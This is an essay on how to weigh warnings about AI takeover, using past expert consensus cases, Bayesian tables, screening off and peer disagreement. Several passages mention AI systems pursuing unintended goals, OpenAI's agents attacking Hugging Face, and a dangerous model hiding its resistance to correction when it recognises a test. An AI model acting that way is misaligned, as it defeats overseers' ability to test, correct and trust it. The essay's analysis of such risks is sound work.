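Another partial count comes from medicine, where researchers sometimes test treatments that doctors already use. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers ten years of cancer trials in leading journals. Of 495 trials of established practices, 64 (13%) contradicted the practice. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 such reversals. Most of these treatments had never been fringe ideas. Researchers may also prefer to test practices they already doubt, so the failure rate for all accepted treatments could be lower.

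### Four ideas that experts accepted

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because he could not convincingly explain what could push a continent through solid rock.

Geologists changed their minds about Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1960s, long after his death. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and rock records the field's direction as it cools. If new sea floor forms at a ridge and spreads both ways, the rocks on either side should carry mirror-image magnetic stripes. Surveys found those stripes, which were very hard to explain if the sea floor stayed still. Within a few years most geologists accepted that the continents move, though Wegener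 had been wrong about what moves them.

In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, blamed a bacterium now called Helicobacter pylori. Marshall drank a culture of it in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer. Better evidence came from trials in which ulcers were much less likely to return in patients who took antibiotics. An American expert panel recommended antibiotics in 1994.

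Eugenics, the programme of improving humanity by controlling who has children, won over a large part of the scientific elite without evidence of this kind. Francis Galton named it in 1883. By the 1920s universities taught it, major foundations funded it, and many American states had laws allowing compulsory sterilisation. The Supreme Court upheld one of them in 1927, by eight votes to one. States sterilised about 60,000 people under these laws.

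Eugenics was partly a moral view that no experiment could confirm, but its supporters also claimed that poverty, crime and low intelligence were inherited in a simple way. Their evidence included family histories in which the same troubles recurred over generations. Poor families would have such histories whether the cause was heredity or poverty, so the histories had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The idea spread because it had the prestige of the new science of genetics and suited the prejudices of powerful people.

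The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced lobotomy, the cutting of connections in the front of the brain, in 1935. He reported that 14 of his first 20 psychiatric patients had improved, but he had followed them only briefly and had no comparison group. Asylums were overcrowded and doctors had little else to offer, so surgeons adopted lobotomy enthusiastically and performed it on tens of thousands of people. Moniz received a Nobel Prize in 1949. Many patients did become calmer, but brain damage alone would also be expected to calm them. The use of lobotomy fell sharply once effective drugs arrived in the 1950s.

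### When a warning works

Warnings about AI takeover are harder to score than theories like continental drift, because people who believe a warning can act to prevent the event, while believing in continental drift doesn't affect whether continents move.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear signal for action to that year. Manufacturers disputed the danger. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of CFCs. Aircraft measurements that year tied the loss to chlorine from CFCs.

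Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action against ozone depletion from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. No one can identify a person who would otherwise have had one of those cancers. By 1994, a book critical of environmentalists was calling ozone depletion a false alarm.

The year 2000 problem was similar in this respect. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch programs fail. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the warning had been a hoax.

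A calculation shows why that conclusion was too hasty. Suppose someone thinks a warning has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose also that a real danger has a 90% chance of causing a disaster if nobody acts, and a 10% chance if people take good precautions. If the danger is imaginary, there will be no disaster either way.

| What people did | Chance of no disaster if the danger is real | Chance of no disaster if it isn't | Credence in the danger after no disaster |
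|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 100% | 9% |
| Took good precautions | 90% | 100% | 47% |

When people have taken good precautions, the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence about whether the danger was real. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning worked, so that claim needs separate evidence. One test is to look at people who ignored the warning. Italy, for example, prepared much less than the United States for the year 2000 computer bug and also had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, though Italian companies also used software that foreign suppliers had repaired.

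### A warning that failed

The biologist Paul Ehrlich can't use this defence for *The Population Bomb*, his 1968 book about overpopulation. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes the book's prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs". Ehrlich added that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". If nothing could prevent the increase, precautions can't explain why it didn't happen.

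Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) says that major famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, although the world's population had more than doubled. The comparison exaggerates how much changed after Ehrlich's book came out, because many of the earlier deaths occurred in China's famine at the start of the 1960s. The figures still rule out anything like the catastrophe he predicted.

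Population Connection, an advocacy group Ehrlich helped found, reports that he replied that he had meant to prevent such horrors, and that nobody could have foreseen the rise in crop yields known as the Green Revolution. But farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the new wheat in 1968, and an American official coined the term in a speech that March, before the book was published. Environmental History's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* also recounts a precedent. Thomas Malthus warned in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply, and new crops and farming methods prevented that.

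Ehrlich was a respected scientist, but his research was on butterflies. According to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*, a senator praised his argument the day after the Washington Post printed an early version of it. The public ignored the book at first. It then sold three million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on The Tonight Show about 20 times, according to Stanford Magazine's *Biologist who warned about population growth*. None of this was new evidence about food. Air & Space's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* blames his warning for a wave of repression around the world, and Dorling, in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, says more cautiously that it influenced oppressive policies.

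### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2013 the European Environment Agency published the largest review of supposedly mistaken warnings, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 health and environmental cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk didn't exist.

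| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm with no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine false alarms were about the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a disease of American corn. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that regulators ignored.

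Swine flu is the most useful of the four cases for thinking about endorsement. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and the outbreak fitted three popular theories about when epidemics return. President Gerald Ford called in the country's leading flu experts, who unanimously backed vaccinating the whole population, though many of them felt he had already decided. One government adviser had earlier suggested storing the vaccine until the danger became clearer, but his committee never properly discussed the idea.

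About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, 107 cases of the disease had been reported, including six deaths. The feared flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, even in countries that hadn't vaccinated anyone, so the vaccine can't explain its absence.

Four in 88 understates how often warnings are wrong. Hansen and Tickner were studying regulation, so their four false alarms leave out the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which is false but led to no regulation. The four also leave out every undecided case. If all 32 of those and all 11 unregulated alarms proved mistaken, there would be 47 false alarms, or 53% of the 88. The true share is probably well below that, since some of the unregulated alarms concerned real hazards.

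Some of their judgments are also disputed. Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier paper on the same 88 cases called highly uncertain risks real and sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. How a case is classified can depend heavily on who classifies it. Hansen and Tickner call Love Canal a real risk, while Kuran and Sunstein use it as their main example of alarm that went beyond the evidence.

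The 88 cases were also not a random sample of warnings. Most came from four sources, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which looked for exaggerated fears. Such a list would leave out warnings that everybody accepted as correct, as well as foolish ones that everybody forgot. Hansen and Tickner's count is good evidence that critics of regulation often dismiss warnings as false alarms too soon, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all warnings are true.

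### Choosing a reference class

One of the four sources reports a much higher share of false alarms. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected before the outcomes of many were known. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. So 42% were false alarms, compared with 5% in the European review. Some individual cases are also classified differently in the two counts. The 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries is a false alarm in the article about Mazur's book and undecided in Hansen and Tickner's table.

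A reference class is the group of past cases from which a base rate is taken. Concern about AI takeover is a public warning about a technology, so it fits Mazur's class, and someone might start with a credence of 58%. But it is also a prediction of worldwide disaster, like those of Malthus, Ehrlich and many religious sects. Every prediction in that class whose date has passed was wrong, so the same person might start close to zero.

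Neither number deserves much trust. Mazur's warnings mostly concerned chemicals and medicines that people were already using, and a valid one might mean a modest increase in illness. The record of doomsday predictions is biased for a different reason. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it, so survivors will always find that every such prediction has failed. (This doesn't excuse Ehrlich, because plenty of people would have survived the famines he predicted.)

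AI takeover also fits other reference classes. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining in the early 1900s to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Someone who compares AI forecasts with his will be more suspicious of them than someone who compares them with forecasts of computing power, which grew exponentially for decades.

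Any list of such ideas made from memory will be biased. Textbooks include Wegener because he was right and leave out thousands of people whose equally unpopular theories were wrong. With warnings the bias can go the other way, because a spectacularly wrong prediction like Ehrlich's makes a better story than a disaster that people prevented. Some lists are one-sided by design. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen possible dangers of superintelligence with past cases where a similar pattern caused serious harm. These cases show that the patterns can be harmful, but not how often they were harmless. *The historical parallels* proposes a broad study of how people have responded to warnings about new technologies, which would be more useful if it included warnings of harms that never happened.

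Asking what distinguished true warnings from false ones may be more useful. In Mazur's cases, warnings based on ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true when few other scares were in the news. The amount of hype made no difference. By these standards, the AI warnings are mixed. Many come from leading researchers, but more through open letters, interviews and resignations than through ordinary research reports. The warnings of September 2026 also arrived during a general alarm about AI.

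### Observation and endorsement

The cases above suggest also checking whether people accepted an idea after a decisive observation or because others endorsed it. An observation is decisive here if the idea predicted it and it would have been very unlikely had the idea been false.

| Idea | What chiefly won acceptance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | Matching magnetic stripes on the sea floor | Right about the movement |
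| Bacteria cause ulcers | Trials of antibiotics | Right for most ulcers |
| CFCs destroy ozone | Measurements over Antarctica | Right |
| Year 2000 problem | Programs failing in tests | Right about the fault, scale disputed |
| Eugenics | Scientific prestige, funding and prejudice | Wrong about heredity |
| Lobotomy | Surgeons' own reports, then a Nobel Prize | Abandoned |
| Population bomb | A bestseller and its famous author | Predicted famines did not happen |
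| Swine flu, 1976 | A unanimous panel of experts | No epidemic |

The pattern is suspiciously neat. These are eight famous cases, not a sample, and knowing that an idea turned out to be right can lead us to call an observation decisive when it wasn't. Supporters of lobotomy also thought they had observations on their side. We can avoid this mistake by asking what people would have seen if the idea had been false. For the calm patients and the magnetic stripes, we can answer that without knowing whether either idea proved right.

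Endorsement can also spread a true idea. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter telling President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Roosevelt couldn't check the physics and had to rely on Einstein's reputation. But the endorsement was based on observation. Physicists had recently split the uranium atom, and Szilard had helped measure the neutrons that could sustain a chain reaction. Ehrlich's admirers relied on him in much the same way, but he had no comparable measurement to show that famine was unavoidable.

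Politicians have mostly accepted the concern about AI the way Roosevelt accepted Szilard's. Fisher and Severini report that two weeks after the extinction statement of 2023, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that the alarm bells about AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it" and that the world must take the warnings seriously. Because politicians relied on the developers' warnings, it matters what the developers had seen.

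Anyone could check that AI had become much more capable, and this part of the case won acceptance much as continental drift did. Toy experiments and the attack on Hugging Face are some evidence that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. But many people who think takeover very unlikely would also have expected AI agents to misbehave sometimes. Nobody has observed a system that could permanently keep control from humans, so acceptance of that last and most important step still depends on argument and endorsement.

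A decisive observation may also be hard to get in time. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for past efforts to prevent a severe new danger at least a decade ahead, where people had little feedback on whether their work was helping. It covered about 20 cases, including the population bomb and the year 2000 problem, and found no clear example. People who seemed to be preparing without feedback usually had something to learn from, such as earlier hurricanes. AI may also provide useful feedback before any catastrophe, or it may be an unusual problem that people must solve on the first attempt. One researcher spent only about half an hour on each case, so the survey is too shallow to show which is true.

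A disaster might not settle the matter even if people survived it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers a pandemic that someone started with AI's help. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and they might never learn that AI had played a part in this hypothetical pandemic, especially if the company running the model had deleted its records. That pandemic would involve misuse, but investigators could have similar trouble proving that an AI system had caused another disaster on its own.

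The ozone case is a better model, because scientists measured the damage and its cause before most of the predicted harm occurred. For AI, researchers on both sides could agree in advance on an experiment in which a safe system would accept correction and a dangerous one would resist. They could then run it on each new generation of models. A dangerous system might hide its resistance if it recognised the test, so acceptance would be weaker evidence of safety than resistance would be of danger.

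## Should growing respectability raise a credence, and should fading attention lower it?

A warning's respectability is evidence of danger only if a real danger would have made the warning more likely to become respectable. We can better judge whether it would have by tracing how a fact about AI could affect what a senator is willing to say in public.

Whether takeover is a real danger depends largely on how very capable AI systems built with something like current methods would behave. Nobody has built such systems, but if they would resist control, today's weaker systems are more likely to show signs of it, such as pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Researchers who see those signs are more likely to worry, and once enough eminent researchers worry, officials and journalists can discuss takeover without embarrassment. Money, politics and public attention can also affect how respectable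 the concern is, even when experts have seen nothing alarming.

Suppose a particular warning sign has a 75% chance of appearing in today's systems if the danger is real and a 25% chance if it isn't. Experts have a 90% chance of becoming worried if the sign appears and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The concern has a 95% chance of becoming respectable if experts are worried, and still a 45% chance if they aren't, because a famous backer or a frightening film might be enough. (All these numbers are invented, as are those in the later examples unless they come from a named person.)

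If the danger is real, the chance that experts worry is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and the chance that the concern becomes respectable is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 80%. If the danger isn't real, the corresponding chances are 30% and 60%. The last column below shows the credence of a person who starts at 5% and learns only the fact in that row.

| What the person learns | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
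|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning sign has appeared | 75% | 25% | 3 | 13.6% |
| Experts are worried | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 10.9% |
| The concern is respectable | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 6.6% |

The evidence gets weaker at each step because factors other than the danger can affect the result. Respectability is still some evidence, though weak, for a person who knows nothing else.

Someone who has seen the warning sign herself already gives the danger a probability of 13.6%. Learning that experts are worried shouldn't raise that probability in this example. Experts who see the sign have a 90% chance of worrying whether or not the danger is real, so their worry has a likelihood ratio of 1 for her.

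Philosophers call this screening off. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) traces the term to Hans Reichenbach. One of its examples is a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that she was there when the crime took place, her presence screens off the fingerprints, and they add no further evidence of guilt.

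People who ignore screening off count the same evidence more than once. If the woman who saw the warning sign multiplied all three ratios in the table, she would get a combined ratio of 9.3 and a credence of 33%, instead of the correct 13.6%. Similarly, a person might read about the attack on Hugging Face, hear a researcher cite it, and then hear a senator cite the researcher. These can easily feel like three separate reasons to worry, even though they all come from the same attack.

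### Argument and authority

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied screening off to experts in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines that Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each tell Arthur something surprising about rocks. Arthur sensibly believes Barry and doubts Charles. But if both then give him equally good, full technical arguments, and he looks up the references and finds that they support both arguments, Barry has at most a small advantage.

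Knowing people's credentials doesn't make their arguments irrelevant, though. If David gives Arthur a convincing argument and Ernie gives him a poor one, David's claim remains far more plausible than Ernie's after Arthur learns that the two have the same credentials. Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a chain like the one above. True claims tend to have good arguments, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. Someone who can't see the argument can therefore infer from the experts' belief that a good one probably exists, but anyone who has the argument doesn't need that inference.

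This principle suits a self-taught writer with an unpopular thesis, since readers who follow it will ignore his lack of credentials. But it also means that readers who already knew his arguments in 2007 should not have become much more confident in the conclusion when Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it in 2023.

Yudkowsky adds the condition that Arthur has to understand the arguments, or they are only impressive noises. Good authorities are also more likely to know about counterevidence, and their sense of how strong an inference is may rest on decades of experience that a reader can't reproduce. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more weight to a claim about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same claim from himself. But because "algebra trumps authority", he still found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

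Very little of the case about AI takeover can be checked the way algebra can, and some of the evidence is secret, including most of what METR found most informative at Anthropic. So when an Anthropic employee such as Evan Hubinger says he is worried, even a reader who knows every published argument learns something about what insiders may have seen.

Philosophers sometimes express this as "evidence of evidence is evidence." The slogan has exceptions, but Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, shows that it holds under a screening-off condition, which roughly requires that the news bear on the claim only through the evidence it points to. An insider's worry probably meets that condition if it reflects only what the insider has seen.

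Respectability may not be evidence that a takeover will happen, because governments that take the danger seriously may act to reduce it. So respectability could be a reason to raise one's credence that AI is dangerous but lower one's credence that it will take over. In a 2023 essay on how people should revise their views about AI, Carlsmith remarked that the world's sympathy for the concern had been a hopeful surprise to some of the most pessimistic people.

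A reader may also think she has heard the whole argument when she hasn't. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes this complaint about the early case for a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Several counterarguments were still unpublished in the early 2000s, and when they appeared, a number of people moved towards expecting a slower change. A careful reader in 2005 could therefore have followed every step of the published case and still been overconfident.

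### When people might have misjudged the argument

The harder problem is that a person can have the whole argument in front of her and still get it wrong. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) discusses evidence about whether someone has reasoned well, which bears only indirectly on the subject she was reasoning about. If a junior doctor has just chosen a treatment and a nurse reminds her that she has been awake for 36 hours, she should be less sure of the treatment, even though the patient's symptoms haven't changed.

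Christensen's most striking example is a logic puzzle. A volunteer is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and he concludes with certainty that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then the experimenters tell him that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong while feeling normal. He argues that the volunteer should become much less confident, even if he is one of the 20% who are immune. The premises still prove the conclusion, and a friend who drank different coffee can stay certain of it, but the volunteer can't trust his own sense that the proof works, so he has to set some of his reasons aside.

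This limits what Yudkowsky's principle can do for an ordinary reader. A good argument makes the speaker's authority unnecessary only if the reader can tell that the argument is good, and readers can check their judgment of it against other people's verdicts. Christensen points out that this check depends on who is using it. If Alice and Ben have the same evidence, Ben can use Alice's conclusion to check whether he has misread it, but Alice can't use her own conclusion to check herself. Similarly, Yoshua Bengio's change of mind in 2023 was evidence for other people but not for Bengio.

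The earlier example can show how much such a check is worth. Suppose the warning sign is hard to recognise, and a reader who studies the data is right 80% of the time about whether it is there. Experts are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of hers. The table compares this reader with one who is always right.

| What the reader concludes | How often she is right | Credence from her own reading | After learning that experts are worried |
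|---|---|---|---|
| The sign is there | Always | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| The sign is there | 80% | 8.9% | 12.8% |
| The sign isn't there | 80% | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| The sign isn't there | Always | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Screening off is complete only in the first and last rows. The fallible reader who saw nothing alarming should more than double her credence when she hears that experts disagree with her, because there is now about a 46% chance that she missed the sign. She would learn less from their disagreement if she and the experts had relied on the same misleading source.

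In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view of how much other people's verdicts should count. If you think, before looking into a question, that someone else is as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree, he argues that you should still think so after you disagree. He considers a case in which you watch a long series of horse races with a friend who is as good a judge as you are, and whenever you disagree about the winner, you feel entitled to be 70% sure that you are right. After enough disagreements, you would have to conclude that you are the better judge without checking a single result, which Elga thinks is absurd.

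The view seems to imply that people should have no opinion on anything their clever friends dispute. Elga replies that it applies neatly only to questions such as multiplication problems, where someone can judge a friend's ability without first settling the disputed question. He contrasts this with abortion. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she never regarded Beth as an equally good judge of abortion.

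Disagreements about AI takeover are more like disagreements about abortion than disagreements about multiplication. People who expect a takeover and people who don't also tend to disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether capable systems will have stable goals, and whether companies will fix problems in time. Each side can cite these other disagreements as proof that the other has poor judgment. Elga's reply would allow both sides to do this, so it protects against stubbornness much less than his horse race example suggests. People's records of predicting AI progress are a more neutral test of judgment, but they are weak evidence of how well someone can predict extinction.

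Other philosophers reject the equal weight view. Weatherson argues that it works only if a person's judgment screens off the evidence she based it on, so that she can no longer use that evidence to show that her opponent blundered. He thinks judgments don't screen off evidence in this way. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, also thinks the original evidence still counts after a disagreement, along with what everyone has concluded from it. He even thinks two people can sometimes reasonably give each other's opinions no weight. But in the case he describes, one person has a credence of 0.7, the other's is slightly lower, and each already accepts that the other's figure is reasonable. That case doesn't help with a dispute in which Yann LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero and Roman Yampolskiy puts it above 99%.

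Even without settling this debate, it seems clear that someone who has assessed the case for AI takeover risk should allow that she may have assessed it badly. The argument is long, nobody can test its most important steps, and her social circle may have influenced her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a similar worry for a religious believer, who might realise that she would have different beliefs if she had grown up somewhere else. Someone who has spent ten years among AI safety researchers should ask whether she would think differently if she had worked elsewhere, and so should someone who has spent ten years in a laboratory where people laughed at those researchers.

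Giving weight to other people's judgments can also reduce worry. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain has to explain why most AI researchers think it unlikely, and why the superforecasters of 2022 put the chance at 0.38% after months of hearing the arguments for concern.

### Ruth, Omar and Clara

Suppose three people all start with a credence of 5%, and then see the concern become respectable in 2023.

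Ruth had dismissed the idea because serious people did, which was reasonable because she had no opinion about machine learning. In the example above, the experts' lack of worry would have lowered her credence from 5% to 2.2%. Now the experts have changed their minds after seeing more evidence, so their new opinion replaces the old one. If all of them were worried, she should go back to 5% and apply the new ratio, which would raise her credence to 10.9%. Real experts are divided, so she should probably end up between 2.2% and 10.9%.

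She can't keep her credence at 2.2% just because serious people used to find the idea silly, as that would mean trusting experts only while they agreed with her. She might also wonder whether their earlier dismissal ever deserved much weight, since few of them had thought about the subject. Because she relies on experts, she should follow surveys of what they believe, even if they later stop worrying. She should give little weight to hearings and headlines, which are less informative.

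Omar has read the arguments and followed the experiments, so he already knows most of what he could learn from the concern's respectability. If GPT-4 alarmed him in March 2023, then Hinton's alarm in May was largely a reaction to something Omar had already taken into account. He should still adjust his credence a little, because some experts know things he doesn't and he may have made a mistake. He should adjust it more if he had found the case weak, since other people who had found it weak have changed their minds. If he had already found it strong, their agreement mostly reassures him that he hadn't misunderstood something.

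Clara always expected the idea to spread, as Vernor Vinge did in 1993. If she thought it had a 95% chance of becoming respectable whether or not the danger was real, its spread should not change her credence in the danger. If she instead gave it a 95% chance if the danger was real and 90% if it wasn't, its spread should raise her credence from 5% to only 5.3%. If it had failed to spread, she would have had to lower her credence to 2.6%.

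Clara could be an enthusiast who thought the truth was bound to come out, or a cynic who thought frightening stories always sell. Both would have expected what happened in 2023, so it gives little support to either view. The details could still surprise them. For example, a cynic who had predicted that film stars and fundraisers would spread the idea might have to reconsider when two of the founders of deep learning did.

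### What if the idea had stayed on the fringe?

Clara's case is an example of a general rule. Before people learn whether something will happen, they can work out what they would believe if it did and if it didn't. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome is, has to equal what they believe now.

We can see why from the figures at the start of this section, which were a 5% credence that the danger is real and a chance of respectability of 80% if it is and 60% if it isn't. On these figures, the danger is real in 50 of every 1,000 possible worlds that fit everything a person knows, and the concern becomes respectable in 40 of those 50. In the other 950 there is no danger, but the concern still becomes respectable in 570 of them.

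If the concern becomes respectable, the person is in one of 610 worlds, and the danger is real in 40 of them, or 6.6%. If it doesn't, she is in one of the other 390, and the danger is real in 10, or 2.6%. Before finding out, she has a 61% chance of going up to 6.6% and a 39% chance of going down to 2.6%:

0.61 × 6.6% + 0.39 × 2.6% = 5%

The rule follows from how she divided up the worlds. The 50 dangerous worlds are split between those where the concern became respectable and those where it didn't, so if they are more common than average in the first group, they must be less common than average in the second. The LessWrong page *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes this as a balance in which a small chance of strong evidence on one side must go with a large chance of weak evidence on the other. Here the possible fall of 2.4 points is larger than the possible rise of 1.6, but it was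 less likely.

If the respectability of the concern is evidence for the danger, then continued obscurity would have been evidence against it. Anyone who in 2015 would have dismissed experts' silence because speaking up would hurt their careers has to accept that the experts' later warnings are weaker evidence for the same reason. If experts would have kept quiet before 2023 and spoken up afterwards whether or not the danger was real, then neither their silence nor their warnings are strong evidence.

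As Carlsmith explains, the rule allows people to predict which way their own opinion will probably move, though it is sometimes taken to forbid this. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, will probably become more confident. The 1% chance of a very large drop in confidence balances the likely small gain.

The rule does limit how likely people can think large changes in their credence are. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their credence will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. If someone at 5% thought there was a 60% chance of later being at 10%, that possibility alone would contribute six percentage points to the average of their possible future credences, so their credence should already be at least 6%. David Thorstad once put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about one in five million. Carlsmith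 works out that this implies at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that would justify even 0.2%. (Thorstad later called his figure too generous, and doubts that such estimates make good sense.) The limit also applies to pessimists, so a person who is 99.9% sure of extinction should see at most a 10% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

This makes it hard to justify waiting for respectable people to worry first. Carlsmith imagines someone who puts the risk below one in a thousand and wants to see a paper in Nature before taking it seriously. If there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear, and it would raise his credence above 1%, then his credence should already be above one in a thousand. Ruth could have made this calculation in 2015. If she thought there was a fair chance that experts would one day be alarmed, and planned to follow their lead, she should already have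 been somewhat worried.

Carlsmith found a similar mistake in his own work. His original 5% estimate included a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of AI by 2070, which implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did. When he imagined facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant. He concluded that his estimate had been too low, without waiting for such a machine to be built.

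Some people should expect to become more worried as AI improves, even if they think a disaster unlikely. Katja Grace gave Carlsmith the example of a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk of dying is 8%. She knows that if there is no waterfall, she will pass a sign saying so after one mile. She will probably pass no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%, a small and predictable increase. If she panics and jumps to 50%, either she has learned something new about the size of the waterfall or she never really believed her first estimate.

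### What the decline after 2023 is worth

Respectability partly receded after 2023, so anyone who had raised their credence because of the rise has to ask whether to lower it again.

The person is now at 6.6%. Suppose she thinks there was a 60% chance that attention would last if the danger was real and a 40% chance if it wasn't. When attention fades, she should drop to 4.5%. She shouldn't drop all the way to 2.6%, which was the right answer if the concern had never become respectable. Had attention lasted, she would have gone up to 9.5%, and since she would have counted that as evidence for the danger, she has to count fading attention as evidence against it.

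Someone who raised her credence in AI takeover because concern about it became respectable should lower that credence when attention fades, unless she can show that the decline in attention had different causes from the rise, and that those causes would have operated whether or not the danger was real.

Political change is the clearest example of a cause of fading attention that has little to do with whether the danger is real. Donald Trump would probably have revoked President Biden's AI order and promoted AI as an opportunity either way. His doing so is still weak evidence against the danger, because no politician would have dared to drop the subject if the danger had become obvious enough. This rules out a danger that was that obvious by 2025, but not a hidden or distant one.

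Commercial competition gave companies a reason to keep quiet whatever they believed, so their silence is little evidence either way. It may even count slightly in favour of the danger. Companies were competing so hard because AI had become more capable and valuable, and if takeover is possible at all, faster progress brings it closer. On the other hand, if employees had become terrified, they might have spoken out sooner. Some did, including Jan Leike in 2024, but the large joint letter came only in July 2026.

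Habituation is harder to judge. Carlsmith notes that people get used to new technology fast, and that an achievement can seem less frightening just because it happens in the ordinary world. That kind of calm is not evidence of safety. But he also says that people who would trust their later selves if those selves were more afraid must also trust them if they are less afraid. Users of AI may have grown calmer because they looked closely at what they feared and found it harmless.

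If that were the explanation, the researchers who looked most closely should have calmed down most. But researchers' estimates of the danger had risen slightly by December 2024, and Hinton and Bengio didn't retract their warnings. If the rise of 2023 was evidence, it was mostly because experts had reacted to what AI could do, and that reaction had not reversed. The attention that faded had mainly depended on politics, money and the news.

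Whether a catastrophe happens, on the other hand, does depend on whether the danger is real. How much the absence of one should reassure someone depends on what they had expected. The table starts from 6.6% and assumes that an AI catastrophe couldn't happen if the danger weren't real.

| Chance the person had given to a catastrophe by the end of 2025, if the danger was real | Credence after none occurred |
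|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 0.7% |

Two years without a disaster are strong evidence against the views of people who confidently predicted one within that time. They are almost no evidence against the views of people who expected one in the 2030s or 2040s, and most of those who gave warnings in 2023 set no such early date. Paul Ehrlich, by contrast, named the decade in which the famines would come. Some of the warnings of 2026 are easier to check. In November, Paul Christiano saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months. If nothing has happened by the summer of 2027, that should count against his view, though not heavily, since he didn't say a disaster was likely.

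The same rule applies to smaller incidents. People who became more worried when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face must think that such attacks are more likely if the danger is real. In that case, each earlier month without one should have made them slightly less worried. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, which means no empirical evidence could reduce that person's concern.

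Given these causes, the decline should probably have lowered a credence in takeover only slightly, unless the person holding it had expected a catastrophe by then. A combined likelihood ratio of 0.9 seems reasonable, though it is a guess, and it would lower 6.6% to 5.9%.

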